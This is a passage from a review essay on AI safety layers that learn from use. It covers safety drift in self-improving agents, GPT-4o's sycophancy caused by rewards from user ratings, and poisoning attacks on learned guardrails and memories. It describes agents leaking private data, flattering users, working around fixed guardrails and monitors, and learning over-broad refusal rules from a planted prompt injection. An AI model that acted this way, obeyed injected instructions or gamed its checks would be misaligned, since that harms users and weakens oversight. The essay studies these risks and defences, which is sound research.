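| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to package malicious projects | Not measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

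The remedies all helped, but none restored safety to its starting level on the three routes that had a starting figure. The reminder about memories did not visibly reduce SE-Agent's performance, since it still fixed 60% of the software faults in a test of 50. But even with the reminder, the agent was far less safe than it had been without a memory.

### Separating drift from attack

An agent may behave badly because someone manipulated it, because it learned a bad lesson from ordinary work, or because it would have made the mistake anyway. In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) designed a test to separate these causes. They call the second endogenous misalignment, meaning that it arises from the agent's own updates.

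The agent is a personal assistant for a fictional user, with 89 linked files of email, calendars, finances and health records. It first completes a series of ordinary tasks, receives feedback, and may change its operating instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switch learning off and give it a second series that tests safety. For example, an assistant praised for collecting every relevant detail might adopt completeness as a general rule, then include an access code in a message to someone who doesn't need it.

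Das and colleagues used learning tasks that never asked for unsafe behaviour and prevented users from editing the agent's files, to rule out an attack. Every safety task had a safe solution. The agent never saw its safety scores, so it couldn't learn from them. The researchers also gave the same safety tasks to a frozen copy of the agent, to rule out mistakes the agent would have made without learning.

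The experiment included 720 safety tests across three models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The learning agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the frozen copies. But the learning agents failed 316 of the safety tests (43.9%), while the frozen copies failed none.

The zero comes from how the tests were chosen. An automatic search rewrote each task up to five times, looking for a version on which the learning agent failed and the frozen copy didn't. Das and colleagues compare this to red teaming, and warn that the cases it finds may not be typical. They also report results for every version the search tried, which give a better idea of the size of the effect:

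| Result on 3,435 task versions | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the learning agent failed | 514 |
| Only the frozen copy failed | 242 |

The learning agent failed 32.2% of the time and the frozen copy 24.3%. More than half of the learning agent's failures were on tasks that the frozen copy also failed, so learning may not have caused them. Some of the other 514 failures probably happened by chance, because two runs of the same agent can differ. The gap of about 8 points is far too large to be chance, but it would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the search had steered towards tasks that the learning agent would fail.

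The results also depend on one model, Kimi K2.5, which both rewrote the tasks and scored the answers. It was also one of the three models tested, and it had the highest failure rate in the selected cases (60.8%, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna). Agents that revised their tools failed 55.8% of the selected tests, compared with 38.8% for those that revised their instructions and 37.1% for those that revised their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked, so it would expose them in every later task where the caller forgot to ask.

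### Must safety decay?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that no society of AI agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another.

Their argument treats safety as a probability distribution, $\pi^*$, which gives every possible output the probability it would have under ideal human standards. They assume that such a standard exists and puts nearly all its weight on a set of safe outputs. If $P_t$ is the distribution of what the agents produce in round *t*, the distance from the ideal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the agents rarely produce outputs that the standard calls for:

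$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z) \log \frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

The central assumption is isolation. In each round the agents train only on text that they have produced and selected themselves, so their next state, $\Theta_{t+1}$, depends on their current state and on nothing new about $\pi^*$. A standard result in information theory then says that the information the agents hold about the ideal can't increase:

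$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover a detail that the first copy lost. But the inequality allows the information to stay the same, so it doesn't prove that safety decays.

The decay comes from a second step, about rare behaviour. Suppose *A* is a kind of safe answer that the agents give with probability $P_t(A)$, and each round's training data has *N* examples. The chance that the data contains no example of *A* is:

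$$\bigl(1 - P_t(A)\bigr)^N \le e^{-N P_t(A)}$$

If *A* accounts for one answer in 10,000 and the agents train on 10,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that *A* won't appear. Wang and colleagues then assume that when neither *A* nor anything similar appears, the agents become less likely to produce *A*, by at least a fixed fraction on average, apart from a small error term. Over many rounds, some rare safe behaviour fades. Its probability moves to either unsafe outputs or other safe ones, and the divergence grows either way.

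The assumption that unseen behaviour fades is plausible, since models do forget what they stop practising, but it already contains most of the conclusion. The result also applies only once some safe behaviour has become rare, and it shows that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety, which is weaker than the "always" in the paper's title. The measure also includes harmless changes, since a society of agents that answered every request with the same polite refusal would diverge enormously from $\pi^*$ without endangering anyone.

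The examples from Moltbook add little evidence. They include agents that developed a religion called Crustafarianism and others that joined a discussion of how to destroy civilisation. Wang and colleagues selected these examples without measuring how common such threads were. Moltbook also isn't clearly isolated, and one of the cases starts with a user urging the agents to overthrow humanity.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Agents built on Qwen3-8B went through 20 rounds of self-improvement, either by reinforcement learning or by storing summaries of their conversations. Both groups became easier to jailbreak and less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of their answers to jailbreak attempts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. But neither group received outside correction, so the experiment can't show that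 the lack of it caused the decline.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't apply to most systems in this field. A person who rejects bad training examples adds outside information about human standards, and so does a fixed reference set if failing it can stop an update. Wang and colleagues propose similar remedies, including an external check on the training data, regular comparison with the original model, and a supply of outside data. Sangfor's guardrail isn't isolated in their sense, because staff confirm each threat before the system learns about it.

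Monitoring ends the isolation only if it changes what the system learns. If an operator watches a dashboard but never rejects an update, the agents keep learning as before. Correction also protects only the behaviour that reviewers look at, and safe behaviour is most likely to fade when it rarely comes up. Developers should therefore test rare, serious cases deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in a sample of traffic.

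### When users reward the wrong answers

A service with real users isn't isolated, but their feedback can still push it in the wrong direction because it reflects what people like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible risk to mental health.

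OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, dated 29 April and quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, dated 2 May and reproduced in part by the programmer Simon Willison, it said that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. The update also added a training reward for answers like those that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together, according to a further passage in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

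An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer wins when:

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

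The ratings don't change which answer scores highest when their weight is below one third, but just above that threshold the model learns to flatter. A developer could test the ratings at a low weight and find them harmless, then cross the threshold later when another change reduces the influence of the main signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the update passed its tests. Evaluations on prepared prompts didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. Users who tried the new version in A/B tests, where some people get the new model and others the old one, rated it well. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on tone and style and hadn't told them to look for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' ratings and released the update. But those ratings were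 poor evidence about sycophancy. They measured users' approval, which is much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to win, so good ratings were to be expected.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after release, and returned users to an earlier version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the company also planned structural changes to its training process. OpenAI's staff chose the changes, ran the tests and approved the release, so this wasn't a self-adapting system. An automatic system that learned from the same ratings would have had the same incentive, and people would have had fewer chances to notice that the model seemed off.

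Researchers had already tried to learn from users' reactions. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models towards answers that users liked and away from those they disliked. That same year, Don-Yehiya and colleagues extended the idea to conversations without rating buttons by using a language model to detect remarks like "great job" or requests to try again. Liu, Zhang and Choi found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that this approach could make a model worse.

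Learning from user feedback can weaken safety because users sometimes praise harmful answers. Liu and colleagues studied two large collections of real conversations. From each collection, they compared 1,000 user messages that led to positive feedback, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 chosen at random. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic. The researchers read some of them and found users thanking the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks in which users were encouraging the model to continue.

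The effect was small, and the labels were rough. When Liu and colleagues checked the model that sorted the feedback on complete conversations, it put only 55.4% of messages in the right category (positive, negative or neither). They also found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common whichever kind of feedback followed, so negative feedback wasn't mainly a reaction to refusals. The second collection, WildChat, gave a better picture of honest praise, which tended to follow clear and demanding requests. Even so, a system that treats all praise as a sign of a good answer will learn from some answers to requests it should have refused, even though the praise may have been sincere.

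### What carries over to a separate guardrail

Most of these results concern agents whose safety depends on the same model, memory or instructions that learning changes. A separate guardrail that the agent can't alter avoids the most direct form of this problem. If the guardrail checks only the user's request, its verdict doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so SE-Agent's new coding strategies wouldn't affect it.

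The whole system could still become less safe if the agent refused fewer of the requests that the guardrail missed. Suppose a fixed guardrail stops 80% of requests for malicious code, and the agent treats the remaining 20% as it treats the rest. With SE-Agent's figures, the share of requests that produce working malicious code would be:

$$0.2 \times 0.6\% = 0.12\% \;\text{ before learning}, \qquad 0.2 \times 20.6\% \approx 4.1\% \;\text{ after}$$

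The guardrail prevents most of the harm in both cases, but successful attacks become about 34 times as common even though the guardrail's error rate hasn't changed.

Some safety judges are less separate from the agent than they appear. SED's judge runs on the agent's own model, so if that model trained itself as Absolute-Zero does, the judge might get worse at recognising harm while the agent became more willing to cause it. SISF's judge is a different model, so changes to the protected model wouldn't affect it.

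A guardrail may also miss harm that doesn't appear in the agent's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts, and tested it on Kimi K2.5. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from tools. An agent can reason sensibly about a task and then call a tool that leaks private data, so a guardrail needs to check what the tool did as well as what the agent planned.

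Guardrails that learn are less exposed to the main cause of these failures. Sangfor trains its guardrail to sort harmful requests from legitimate ones, so safety is part of the score used in training. Retraining a guardrail on one threat can still weaken it against others. The Sangfor guardrail's score on mathematical obfuscation, for example, fell during the role-play round. A guardrail that relaxed its rules whenever users complained would be closer to the GPT-4o case, because it would be learning from users' approval.

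An agent could also learn to work around a fixed guardrail. If a blocked action counts as a failed task, an agent that learns from success may come to prefer actions that get through, including some that the guardrail should have stopped. This could happen without an attacker or any intent to deceive. The guardrail's results on its own reference set would stay the same, so a developer would have to test the current agent and the guardrail together to find the problem.

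## Can hostile users control what the system learns?

Ordinary use can cause a safety layer to drift, and a hostile user can try to cause this deliberately by poisoning the data it learns from. An attacker may want the system to allow harmful requests, so that the toll-road assistant, for example, starts explaining how to evade tolls. An attacker may also want it to refuse legitimate requests. For example, a blackmailer could threaten to make the assistant turn away every customer who asks about a bill.

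An attacker's options depend on their access. Anyone can send the service requests or leave text where an agent will read it. Many services also accept feedback, such as ratings or complaints about refusals. An employee, or someone who has broken into the company's systems, might be able to write lessons directly into the store.

### Older systems with the same weakness

Email filters had this problem long before language models did. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. The attacker sent spam full of ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate mail.

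Automatic signature generators were closer to today's learned rules. They looked for worms in network traffic and wrote patterns, called signatures, to block similar traffic. In 2006, Chung and Mok described "allergy attacks", in which an attacker tricks the generator into writing a signature that matches normal traffic. The same year, Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker could obstruct this kind of learning even when every training example had the correct label.

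Other attackers tried to make a system more permissive. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Rubinstein and colleagues showed in 2009 that an attacker could add a little more traffic each week until the detector accepted a real attack as normal.

The best-known public case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay is a weaker precedent than it seems, because some of its worst messages came from a feature that repeated text on request rather than from learning.

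### How one attack taught SED to refuse

Noor and Jiang showed that an attacker with no special access could make SED refuse legitimate work. They tested an agent built on a Nemotron model in a simulated Slack workspace. They hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed. SED's judge correctly labelled the episode harmful, and SED wrote a policy about it.

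SED wrote policies that treated membership changes as dangerous even when the user asked for them, rather than telling the agent to ignore only those that come from material it reads. Noor and Jiang then froze the memory and gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as inviting a colleague, in each of ten runs. The agent completed 18 of the 50 tasks. With a control copy of SED that had learned from a different injection, it completed all 50, so the drop came from what SED had learned from this particular injection.

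The agent still completed every unrelated task. The original injection failed in all 60 trials, while an undefended agent had followed it in all six of its trials. A rule against adding anybody also keeps out the outsider, which makes this result less reassuring. All 60 trials used the injection that had caused the lesson, so they don't show whether the poisoned copy resisted other attacks equally well.

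The poisoned agent completed 52% of the tasks in a second batch of ten runs, compared with 36% in the first, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In both batches, the agent failed at least one legitimate task in every run. Repeating the attack didn't broaden the policy. Later ordinary use brought the success rate back to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the policy, and the agent still had trouble adding several people at once.

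Three things have to happen for this attack to work, and the chance of success is the product of their probabilities, each given the steps before it:

$$P(\text{poisoned}) = P(\text{agent obeys}) \times P(\text{judge spots the harm}) \times P(\text{policy is too broad})$$

A better judge makes the attack more likely to succeed, because SED learns only from attacks that its judge detects. A more resistant agent stops the attack by ignoring the injections. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each ignored them in all 16 trials, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. A second vulnerable model, gpt-oss-120b, obeyed them, and SED again learned to refuse legitimate tasks, though SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow policy.

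Sixteen trials can't show that a model is safe from this attack. A model that obeyed 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16. The attacker also needs only one success. If an agent obeys an injection with probability *p*, the chance that it obeys at least one of *n* independent attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attacks on stronger agents take longer and are easier to notice, but they can still succeed.

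### Five attempts to corrupt SED directly

Noor and Jiang also tried to interfere with SED's judge, its policies and the way it organises them. All five attempts failed:

| What they tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Getting SED to copy the attacker's instruction into a policy | The policy writer described the attack without copying the instruction |
| Flooding the memory to bury a useful policy | The search still ranked the useful policy highly because it was relevant |
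| Adding related policies so that SED would merge them into an unsafe one | SED kept the protection or strengthened it |
| Planting false records of harm that never took place | The judge was not fooled in any of 10 cases |
| Splitting a harmful act into steps that looked innocent | The judge recognised the harm in all three cases |

The false records would have given attackers an easier way to cause refusals if the judge had accepted them as true, because an attacker could then have poisoned SED without getting the agent to do anything harmful. The judge instead assessed what the agent had done and ignored the claims in the material it read.

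These results are encouraging, but the tests were very small. A judge that accepted false records a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in 10 cases. A judge that missed half of the split-up attacks would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three in the test.

The tests also used a stronger setup than the original SED. Noor and Jiang used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to judge episodes and write policies, whichever model ran the agent. In the original, a model weak enough to obey the injection would also judge its own actions. These experiments don't show whether such a judge would resist the same attacks.

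### Checking a rule's breadth before storing it

A legitimate counterexample, as described earlier, reduced the damage to SED. Noor and Jiang also built an automatic breadth check, which acts as a write gate. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes eight legitimate requests involving the same kind of action as the attack. For the Slack attack, these include adding one person, adding several, inviting a colleague and inviting an outsider. The model doesn't see the tasks that the researchers will use for testing.
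2. The gate looks for signs that the rule is too broad. A program checks whether the rule restricts actions such as adding or inviting people without considering who asked for them. A model also checks whether the rule would reject any of the eight requests. A problem on either check is enough to count the rule as too broad.
3. The policy writer narrows a broad rule by exempting requests that come from the user, while keeping the protection against the original attack. It gets at most two tries.
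4. The gate accepts the new version if it still detects the attack and is no longer too broad. If neither try succeeds, the gate stores the narrowest version that detects the attack and logs the case.

In the ten runs used to evaluate the check, 15 proposed rules were already narrow enough. The policy writer successfully narrowed nine more, and one remained too broad. SED stored that rule anyway, so the gate errs towards refusing when it can't find a good rule.

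The table shows the share of legitimate tasks that each poisoned agent completed. The original attack failed in all 60 trials under each condition.

| Remedy | Nemotron agent | gpt-oss-120b agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| Legitimate counterexample | 82% | 72% |
| Breadth check | 88% | 60% |

Both remedies helped, but the results don't show which is better. They differed by only three tasks out of 50 on Nemotron, and their order reversed on gpt-oss-120b. One possible reason, which Noor and Jiang didn't test, is that the breadth check produces a more precise policy, which helps only if the agent applies it correctly. The gpt-oss-120b figures are harder to interpret because they cover only the two tasks that this agent could do reliably before poisoning. The number of trials behind them is also unclear, since ten runs of two tasks couldn't produce 44% or 72%.

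The breadth check doesn't require anyone to supply a counterexample, and it covers more cases. The Nemotron agent could add several people at once in 8 of 10 runs with the breadth check, compared with 3 of 10 with the single counterexample. However, the agent still failed at least one legitimate task in half of the runs with the breadth check.

The program in the second step checks for one mistake, a rule that ignores who made the request. This suits prompt injection, where the same action is safe if the request comes from the user and dangerous if it comes from a stranger's text. It wouldn't help with the toll-road assistant's rules about customers' questions, because the evader and the honest customer are both users. For those rules, the gate would depend on the model to generate the question about driving without a tag and to detect that the rule blocks it.

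### Poisoning Membrane's memory

Choi and colleagues tested Membrane against attackers with more access. They prepared it with 80 pairs of requests from HarmBench, then added poisoned entries at rates of 10% and 20%. Some entries described legitimate requests as harmful, to cause refusals, and others described harmful requests as legitimate, to cause a breach. They suppressed the guardrail's normal mechanism during the attack.

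One attacker controlled the feedback, so every false lesson had to pass through Membrane's own learning process. Another knew the exact format of the cells and wrote them directly into the store. The table shows the results at the 20% rate:

| Attacker's access | False refusal rate when the aim was refusals | Attack success rate when the aim was a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Controls the feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
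| Writes to the store | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Writes to the store, but unvetted entries have a low weight | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The percentages all fit a test of 240 requests. If that was the size, the rise in attack success from 2.1% to 2.5% came from a single request. The attacker who controlled the feedback caused 11 more false refusals, which could also be chance. The attacker with write access caused 51 more, which is far too many to be chance. At the 10% rate, false feedback had no effect on refusals, but direct writing doubled them to 22.1%.

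False feedback meant to cause a breach may have had the opposite effect. The false refusal rate in that test rose from 5.0% to 9.2%, although this too could be due to chance. Membrane was hard to breach partly because its guardrail treats retrieved cells only as advice. The relevance check also removed between a third and just under half of the poisoned cells that the search retrieved.

The last row of the table depends on provenance. Membrane ranks cells by how closely they match a request, multiplied by a weight. Choi and colleagues gave ordinary cells a weight of 1 and unvetted ones a weight of 0.1. With $\phi$ for an embedding and $w_m$ for the weight of cell *m*, its score for request *x* is:

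$$\text{score}(x,m) = w_m \times \frac{1+\cos(\phi(x),\phi(m))}{2}$$

An unvetted cell that matches the request perfectly scores 0.1, while a full-weight cell on an unrelated subject, with a cosine of zero, scores 0.5. The search returns 15 cells, so unvetted cells will almost never appear if the store has at least 15 full-weight ones, and none were retrieved in the tests.

The low weight therefore shuts out new lessons until they are vetted, and it would block useful ones as effectively as harmful ones. If a lesson counts as vetted, and so gets full weight, once it passes through the normal learning process, an attacker who controls the feedback can still poison the memory. If only a person can give a lesson full weight, the system no longer adapts by itself. Choi and colleagues report the low-weight results only for the attacker who wrote directly to the store.

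The poisoning tests did not include an attacker who also knows the instructions given to the guardrail's model. This attacker could write permitting conditions designed to exploit those instructions, and may have a better chance of causing a breach. The tests also covered only chat requests, so they don't show how a poisoned memory would affect an agent.

### Records of origin and estimates of trust

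A system could ask a model how trustworthy an entry looks instead of relying on provenance, but Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that this could fail badly. They studied an agent that looks up medical records and shares one memory among all its users. An ordinary user can send requests that leave false entries in this memory, which later cause the agent to return one patient's data when somebody asks about another.

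The defence gave each new entry a trust score based partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with the maximum score, although 54 were poisoned. An attacker can make an entry sound convincing but usually can't change a reliable record of who supplied it.

The attack worked much better on an empty memory. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty and 6.67% when it already held six correct entries, two of them about the same patient. The success rate rose from 6.67% to 38% when the agent retrieved ten entries for each request instead of three. The test covered one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not apply to other cases. But it suggests that systems such as SISF and SED, which can start with no lessons, may be easiest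 to poison in their first days.

This agent's memory stored examples of how to do a task, and the agent was not a safety layer. The false entries made it do the wrong thing rather than refuse. Noor and Jiang also describe TBA and SkillPoison, two attacks intended to make agents that learn reusable skills carry out harmful actions. The resistance to breaches seen in SED and Membrane may therefore not extend to learning agents in general.

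### Votes from a single user

Many services let users vote on answers, and some developers train on those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated what one hostile user could do with them. The user can't write the model's answers, but can word a request so that the model sometimes gives the false answer the user wants, then vote for that answer. The main experiments trained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. The hostile user supplied 10% of them, and the rest represented ordinary feedback.

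The votes could make the model choose false statements about an invented animal. In multiple-choice questions, it chose them 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. But when asked open questions about the animal, the model went back to its original answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave the false information only 16% of the time.

Votes for insecure code had a stronger effect. The trained model left out a standard check on web connections in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. Most models can already both refuse a request and comply with it, so votes might shift that choice too, but the experiments didn't test refusals.

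The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the total, so a busy service isn't necessarily safer than a quiet one. In a multiple-choice test on false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 73% after training on 100 hostile examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. One person could easily cast 100 votes.

The effect also depends on the training method. These results came from KTO, which learns from separate likes and dislikes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was only 11% in multiple-choice questions about the animal and 5% in open answers. None of the safety layers described so far trains directly on anonymous votes, so the study is mainly a warning to developers who might start doing so.

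### When systems share their lessons

If companies shared learned rules, those learned from an attack on one company could protect all the others, but a single poisoned rule could also affect them all. CAITLYN has an optional channel through which users can upload attack samples and rules. Liang and colleagues recognise that an attacker could pose as an ordinary user and submit fabricated attacks to cause false alarms or let real attacks through.

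Liang and colleagues turn the channel off by default. When a user turns it on, security experts examine uploaded rules before they take effect on other machines. The researchers haven't tested these protections against a poisoning campaign, which they call an open research direction. They acknowledge that a plausible but harmful rule might get past the experts, and that an attacker who took over an operator's account could bypass the whole process.

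Some protections also apply to rules that CAITLYN learns locally. The model that writes rules never sees the raw text of the attack, which makes it harder for an attacker to give it instructions. By default, CAITLYN also waits an hour between attempts to write new rules and makes at most ten attempts a day. These limits stop an attacker from running up large bills, but an attacker could use up the day's attempts by sending ten decoys before launching the real attack.

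### What a certified bound guarantees

Tests cover only the attacks that researchers think of. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates an upper bound on the damage that any poisoning strategy could do under certain assumptions. The system learns from one example at a time. With a fixed probability ε, the attacker chooses the example, and otherwise it comes from honest data. The attacker can see everything the system has learned and adapt to it, but each poisoned example must stay within set limits.

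A simple case shows why a limit is possible. Suppose a detector learns the average number of requests a customer sends in an hour. After each new observation *z*, it moves its estimate θ a small step η towards the observation:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t$$

Suppose also that the true average is μ and that no poisoned observation can exceed it by more than *d*. The attacker does best by always choosing the largest value allowed, and the long-run average estimate is then:

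$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon(\mu + d) = \mu + \varepsilon d$$

If the true average is 20 requests, the attacker controls 5% of the observations, and *d* is 100, the attacker can raise the estimate to 25 on average. A slow attack can't raise that average further.

For harder problems, Bose and colleagues use a more general bound. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the system is in state θ, and let θ′ be its state after the next example. For a suitable function λ, which the researchers can choose:

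$$\text{long-run average damage} \;\le\; \sup_{\theta,\,z}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta)\Bigr)$$

Over a long period, the rises and falls in λ cancel out. The average damage therefore equals the average of the expression in brackets, which can't exceed that expression's largest possible value. λ has to be chosen well for this limit to be tight enough to be useful.

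Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which make decisions by adding up weighted features. In image tests where the attacker controlled 1% to 5% of the data, every attack they tried did less damage than the limit. The researchers leave deep neural networks, which include language models, to future work.

The guarantee doesn't cover a system like SED. In the example above, one observation moves the estimate only slightly, but one episode can lead SED to write a policy that affects every later membership request. The guarantee also assumes a fixed ε, which an attacker could exceed by opening more accounts and supplying a larger share of the data. Finally, it limits average damage, which could be low even if a rare failure were severe.

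### Is it easier to cause refusals than a breach?

SED and Membrane were easier to push into refusing harmless requests than into allowing harmful ones. Both systems are built to learn from harm, so an attacker who wants refusals can submit a real attack and let the system overreact. To cause a breach, an attacker has to teach the system that something harmful is acceptable, which means getting past a judge or a guardrail's model that may already recognise the harm.

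But attackers can also cause a breach without poisoning anything, by finding a request that the guardrail already misses. With its memory prepared and unpoisoned, Membrane still let through 53.2% of harmful AgentHarm tasks presented with persuasive arguments. Its resistance to poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how often harm gets through overall.

The pattern could also reverse in a system that learns what to allow. Such a system might learn from complaints about refusals, for example, which an attacker can fake. The attacker that Choi and colleagues did not test could exploit Membrane's permitting conditions in a similar way.

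The evidence that refusals are easier to cause than breaches comes from only these two systems. Noor and Jiang tested SED on one kind of task in one simulated workplace, and Membrane's own developers tested it on one collection of requests. These results show that poisoning can cause over-refusal, but they don't justify assuming that other self-adapting safety layers would resist a breach.

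## How can automatic changes be checked and reversed?

A person who read every new lesson before it took effect could stop many bad ones, whether they came from an attacker or from ordinary use. But self-adapting systems can produce lessons faster than people can read them, and reading a lesson doesn't always reveal what it will do.

In an example Slater gives, SISF responded to a request about identity theft by writing a rule with a pattern for phrases like "avoid detection". The same rule would have caught a request for suicide instructions that got past SISF when Slater allowed only similarity rules. This was luck, and a reviewer who thought the rule was about identity theft would have had no reason to expect it. Depending on the rest of its wording, the pattern might also block someone who asks why some tumours avoid detection on a scan.

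The effect of one lesson can also depend on the others. SED gives the agent only a few policies for each request, so a new policy about refunds could push out an older one about toll evasion, even if both are well written. A reviewer who read only the new policy would miss this problem.

### What a reviewer can see

| Form of the change | What a reviewer can read | What reading doesn't reveal | How to remove it |
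|---|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | The exact wording that triggers the rule | Which legitimate requests contain that wording | Switch off the rule |
| Similarity rule | The example request and the threshold | Which other requests count as similar | Switch off the rule |
| Written policy | Its scope, conditions and response | How the agent will interpret it, and when the search will select it | Delete it and check any policies built on it |
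| Memory cell | The conditions for blocking and permitting | When the search will select it, and how much the guardrail's model will rely on it | Delete it and check later cells |
| New weights | The training examples | What the model learned from them | Restore an earlier version or retrain |

A text pattern is the easiest rule to check, because a reviewer can run it on last month's requests and list every one it would have blocked. The same method works for a similarity rule, although reading the rule doesn't show which requests fall within its threshold.

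A written policy is easier to understand than a pattern, but its effects are harder to predict. Agents sometimes refuse requests that a policy exempts, so Noor and Jiang suggest that developers check how a new policy changes the agent's behaviour before storing it permanently. This means running the agent on legitimate tasks with and without the policy, which takes longer than matching a pattern.

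When an update changes a model's weights, a reviewer can read only the data used to train them. Sangfor's guardrail has 1.7 billion parameters, and each round of learning adds between about 2,000 and 2,800 training examples. Reading 2,740 examples from the gambling round at 30 seconds each would take nearly 23 hours, and the reviewer still wouldn't know what the guardrail had learned from them.

### Approval before release and inspection afterwards

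SISF's dashboard lets people inspect a rule only after it takes effect. Slater presents this as a way to have human oversight without slowing the system down. Inspecting rules afterward limits how long a bad rule stays in use if somebody finds it, but it can't protect the first customers the rule wrongly blocks.

SISF wrote about 240 rules in each run of 520 attacks. GPT-4 Turbo needs about eight minutes to write them, and the whole run costs $2 to $3 in OpenAI fees. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each rule, reading the request that led to it and checking some of the past requests it would have blocked, reviewing all 240 would take 20 hours.

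Operators could save time by reviewing a rule only when it first blocks something. In Slater's held-out test, 45 of 159 rules blocked any of the new attacks. Reviewing those 45 would take less than four hours, compared with more than 13 for the full set. Any rules that blocked only legitimate requests would add a little time to the shorter review. The drawback of waiting is that the first request a rule blocks may be legitimate.

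Requiring approval before new rules are released would probably make SISF only slightly less safe. Its judge checks every answer before the user sees it, so it would usually stop similar attacks while a rule waited for approval. The main drawback would be about a second of delay and another call to the judge for each request the rule would have blocked.

SISF can also flag a request without blocking it. The system could limit each new rule to flagging until a person approves the rule, though Slater doesn't propose this. The main model would still answer the flagged requests, and the judge would check the answers. The reviewer could then see which requests the rule would have blocked, with the judge's verdict on each answer. This would provide much of the evidence that SISF loses when a rule starts blocking immediately.

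SED has no such backup, because its judge reads an episode only after the agent has finished. If approving a policy takes a day, the same attack may keep working until then.

### Confirming the threat instead of each change

At Sangfor, the security team confirms each threat instead of approving thousands of separate examples. Ming and colleagues explain that the team prepares a document defining what does and doesn't count as part of the threat. For gambling, requests for help with betting or cheating and encouragement to gamble count. Academic discussion and advice against gambling don't, even if they use the same words.

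Having people confirm threats is an efficient use of their time, but the training examples and the checks on them then both depend on the document describing the threat. One model uses it to write the examples, and another turns its definition into instructions for checking their labels. If the team wrongly included every question about betting odds in that definition, the first model would write examples that matched the mistake, and the automatic checks would probably approve them.

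Ming and colleagues claim that human confirmation makes the loop hard to poison. They didn't test this with a poisoning attack, but it is plausible, since an attacker would have to fool the security team as well as a model. However, the security team confirms the threat before training begins, so it can't yet know whether the new guardrail will refuse too much.

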